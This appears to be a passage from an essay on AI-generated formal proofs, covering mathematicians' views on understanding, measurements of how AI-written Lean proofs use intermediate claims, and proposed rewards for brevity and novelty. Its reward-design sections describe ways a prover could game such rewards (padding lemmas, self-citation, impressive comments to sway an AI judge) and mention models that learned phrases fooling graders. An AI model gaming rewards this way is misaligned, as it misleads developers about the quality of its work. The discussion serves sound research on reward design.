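Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this but not with the ranking of goals. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and treat understanding as a means to that end, to those who do the reverse. He doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, including himself, that their attitude is wrong. But he agrees that people learn from working on problems they can't solve. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes, and he later understood the theory of these differences much better than he would have otherwise.

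Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. Doğan thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that building on machine proofs that a checker has verified adds to the mathematical toolkit.

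Others value the checking itself. Hales cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A long proof that nobody enjoys reading can still meet that standard. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor reports that checking also helps research in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, the researchers can take bigger risks with the others. Taylor uses AI-written Lean code mainly to confirm quickly that a theorem is correct, but says that formalizing a theorem by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it.

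People can also come to understand an AI proof after it appears. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had worked through and understood the AI-written proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. In October, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve logic puzzles, and Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Explanation and shorter proofs are two of the signs of understanding. But these are famous problems that attract experts, and a routine theorem released at once with hundreds of others may get no such attention.

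### How machine-written proofs differ from human ones

Training a model only on a proof checker's verdicts does not reward it for organizing its proofs well. Heather Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, asked whether systems that prove lemmas automatically might impede understanding if their proofs are terrible. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how well AI-written proofs use intermediate claims, which is one part of this problem.

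Aryal randomly sampled 96 projects, with about 36,000 theorems, from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with Mathlib, two human research projects, and the AI-written proof of sphere packing described below. Aryal compiled everything against the same version of Mathlib and measured the proof terms, which don't depend on how the author laid out the text.

An intermediate claim shortens a proof only if the proof uses it more than once. Suppose a claim's own proof has p steps and the main proof uses the claim u times. Proving the claim once, instead of repeating its proof at each use, removes (u − 1) × p steps, but naming and citing it adds u + 1. If a claim has a ten-step proof and is used three times, this removes 20 steps and adds four. If it is used only once, the proof becomes two steps longer.

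Aryal also removed all the intermediate claims from each proof and had a program look for repeated pieces. This gives an estimate of how much shorter the proof could become if it proved each repeated piece once and reused it. The table shows how much of this possible compression the authors' own claims could achieve:

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | Sphere packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
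| Proofs with at least one intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% |
| Proofs that are longer with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Possible compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, for proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

The AI-written proofs state many claims that don't shorten the proof, and they repeat pieces that would be worth naming. The last row is the fairer comparison because automatic tactics add long, repetitive stretches to the proof term that no author could reorganize, and 21% of OpenAI's proofs use such tactics, compared with 4% of Mathlib's. This automation accounts for most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs.

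OpenAI's proofs also used a different mix of steps from Mathlib's. The difference was 5.8 times as large as the small difference between random samples of Mathlib and the rest of the library. When Aryal excluded automation, the ratio was still 3.4 to 3.9, though some of this may reflect different subject matter.

None of these numbers measures understanding directly. Proofs in Mathlib use 74% of their intermediate claims only once. Such claims make a proof longer but may help a reader follow it. Aryal's program also counts only identical pieces as repetition, so it can't detect whether a lemma is general enough to cover different cases, which is usually why mathematicians value a lemma.

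The possible reductions in length are also small. Naming the repeated pieces would have halved the length of only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs. Mathlib is a demanding standard because reviewers polish its proofs, and the human research code comes from just two efforts. The results are good evidence that these AI systems organize proofs less efficiently than people do, but weak evidence about how much anyone could learn from the proofs.

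### Shortening the sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators solved it in 24 dimensions, and in March 2026 the company Math, Inc. announced a formal proof. An employee told Scientific American that the company gave its AI system, Gauss, only the paper.

The code came to about 500,000 lines. Hales says later pruning reduced it to about 200,000. Math, Inc. (2026) used Gauss itself to reorganize and shorten the code. Scientific American gives about 120,000 lines for the 24-dimensional proof, perhaps because the larger figures include related work in eight dimensions.

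By the larger figures, three-fifths of the code was unnecessary, but Lean's verdict did not reflect this. Shortening the code also doesn't seem to have made it well organized. Aryal measured the code in the company's public repository and found that it achieved a smaller share of its possible compression than any other collection in the study. The measurement excludes about 20% of the repository's theorems, which no longer compiled with the newer version of Mathlib.

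The theorem already had a proof that specialists understood, so the formal version mainly added certainty. Badly organized Lean code is a bigger problem when it is the main record of a new result, because readers have to extract the ideas from it.

### Rewards for brevity and reuse

Developers could add a second reward for the quality of proofs that Lean has accepted. Brevity is the easiest quality to score. Aryal lists several tools for shortening proofs, including ProofOptimizer, a model trained to simplify proofs that more than halves their length on competition benchmarks. Machine proofs don't have to be long. When researchers compared an early Lean prover's proofs with Mathlib's in 2021, the machine's proof was shorter in over a third of cases.

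A model can satisfy a brevity reward in ways that don't help a reader, depending on what the reward counts:

- If it counts lines, the model can put several tactics on one line.
- If it counts tactics, the model can call a powerful automatic one. The tactic `tauto` proves that "p and q" implies "q and p" in one step, but the longer proof shows how.
- If it counts the steps in the proof term, the model can remove claims that it uses only once, including those that made the argument readable.
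- If it counts only the main theorem's proof, the model can move the work into lemmas.

The last trick is sometimes an improvement, because other proofs can use the lemmas. A reward based on how many later proofs cite a lemma would encourage this. Such a reward is closer to what mathematicians mean by a fruitful method, but a trivial fact such as n + 0 = n would score very well. A model that also writes the later proofs could raise its reward by citing its own lemmas needlessly.

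Scoring a lemma by the number of steps it saves would exclude trivial facts but reward padding. If a model stretches a ten-step proof to 100 steps and uses the lemma five times, the apparent saving rises from 40 steps to 400. A better measure would compare the lemma with the shortest known alternative and count only uses in projects that the model didn't write. Such uses may take months or years to appear, which is too slow for a training step.

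### Rewards for novelty and interest

Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, developed a score for how unusual a proof's route is. For a theorem added to Mathlib on a given date, the program works like this:

1. It lists the earlier definitions and theorems that the proof term relies on and groups them into families.
2. It finds the 32 theorems with the most similar statements in a version of Mathlib from before that quarter.
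3. From their proofs, and from the wider library, it estimates how likely each family was to appear.
4. It adds up the surprise from each family, giving more weight to families that reveal more about the route.

The formula is:

```
score = sum over families of (weight × −log(probability))
```

With natural logarithms and a weight of 1, a family with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the score, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. Using earlier snapshots matters because a route that was surprising when someone found it may later become standard.

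To test the score, Somani showed mathematicians 76 pairs of topology proofs and asked which proof in each pair took the less standard route. PriorProof agreed with the majority of three raters on 53 pairs, or about 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It got 11 of the 12 hand-picked contrasts right, but only 42 of the other 64 pairs. The raters were unanimous on just 49 pairs. Somani had excluded a fourth rater, who typically spent about seven seconds on each pair.

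A model could raise its PriorProof score by adding irrelevant material from an unrelated field or by taking a long detour. Somani built a check for detours inside proofs, but it was inactive in the study because the program couldn't extract the parts of the proof terms it needed. Somani therefore advises against using the score alone as a reward until there are much stronger safeguards. PriorProof also misses some of the most valuable kinds of novelty, including new definitions and new connections between familiar tools. Thurston singled out unifying definitions, such as that of a group, as a great help in communicating ideas.

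*Proof Perplexity* (2026) scores a proof by how hard its steps are to reconstruct. This could identify an insight, since a good prover would struggle to guess it. But a pointless step is also hard to guess, so using the score as a reward might encourage obscure proofs.

A language model could instead judge directly whether a theorem or proof is interesting. The closest evidence comes from Somani's study, where the best of four setups, using GPT-5 mini, matched the raters on 60 of the 76 pairs. PriorProof matched them on 53, but the difference could be chance. When Somani ran the same GPT-5 mini setup twice, its answers differed on 17 of 100 presentations, which included some repeated pairs.

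The question was also limited to whether a proof took a standard route, and a proof can be unusual without being interesting. Nobody trained a prover to win the judge's approval, either. Such a prover might learn to write impressive comments or choose fashionable topics, just as other models learned phrases that made graders accept wrong answers.

All these scores are safer for choosing which proofs people should read than for training. Aryal similarly distinguishes between using a proof's size as a target and as a measurement. A developer could train a model on the proof checker's verdicts, then compare the length and reuse of its proofs before and after training. Because training wouldn't reward the model for changing either measure, a change would be better evidence that its mathematics had changed.

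### Whether progress needs human understanding

Thurston defines success by what people can understand, so he would not count a library that only machines could use as progress, however many theorems it contained. Someone who mainly wants reliable results, as Hales does, can accept more of such a library. For example, an engineer who needs to know that a calculation stays within a certain limit can use a theorem without following its proof.

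People still have practical reasons to want understanding, since they currently choose most of the problems and decide whether a definition captures the intended idea. The declaration's signatories add that students learn to ask new questions through years of work on old ones. If machines take over that work, fewer people may be able to direct the machines or judge their results. Better AI reviewers and conjecturers could reduce this dependence on people, but the problem-writing systems described earlier still relied on human-written problems for direction.

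For self-improvement in the narrow sense, later systems need only methods they can reuse. A prover can reuse a theorem by citing it, but a method is harder to reuse if it appears only within thousands of lines of proof and no lemma states it in general form. The missed repetitions that Aryal found suggest that some useful pieces have not been extracted as lemmas, although a model might still learn from them by training on the full proof.

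Researchers could use three copies of one prover to test whether a long AI proof contains methods that machines can reuse, whether or not any person understands them. They would give one copy only the final theorem, give another the theorem and its lemmas, and train the third on the whole proof. All three would then attempt new problems in the same area with the same amount of computing. If the second or third copy solved more problems than the first, the proof would contain reusable methods.
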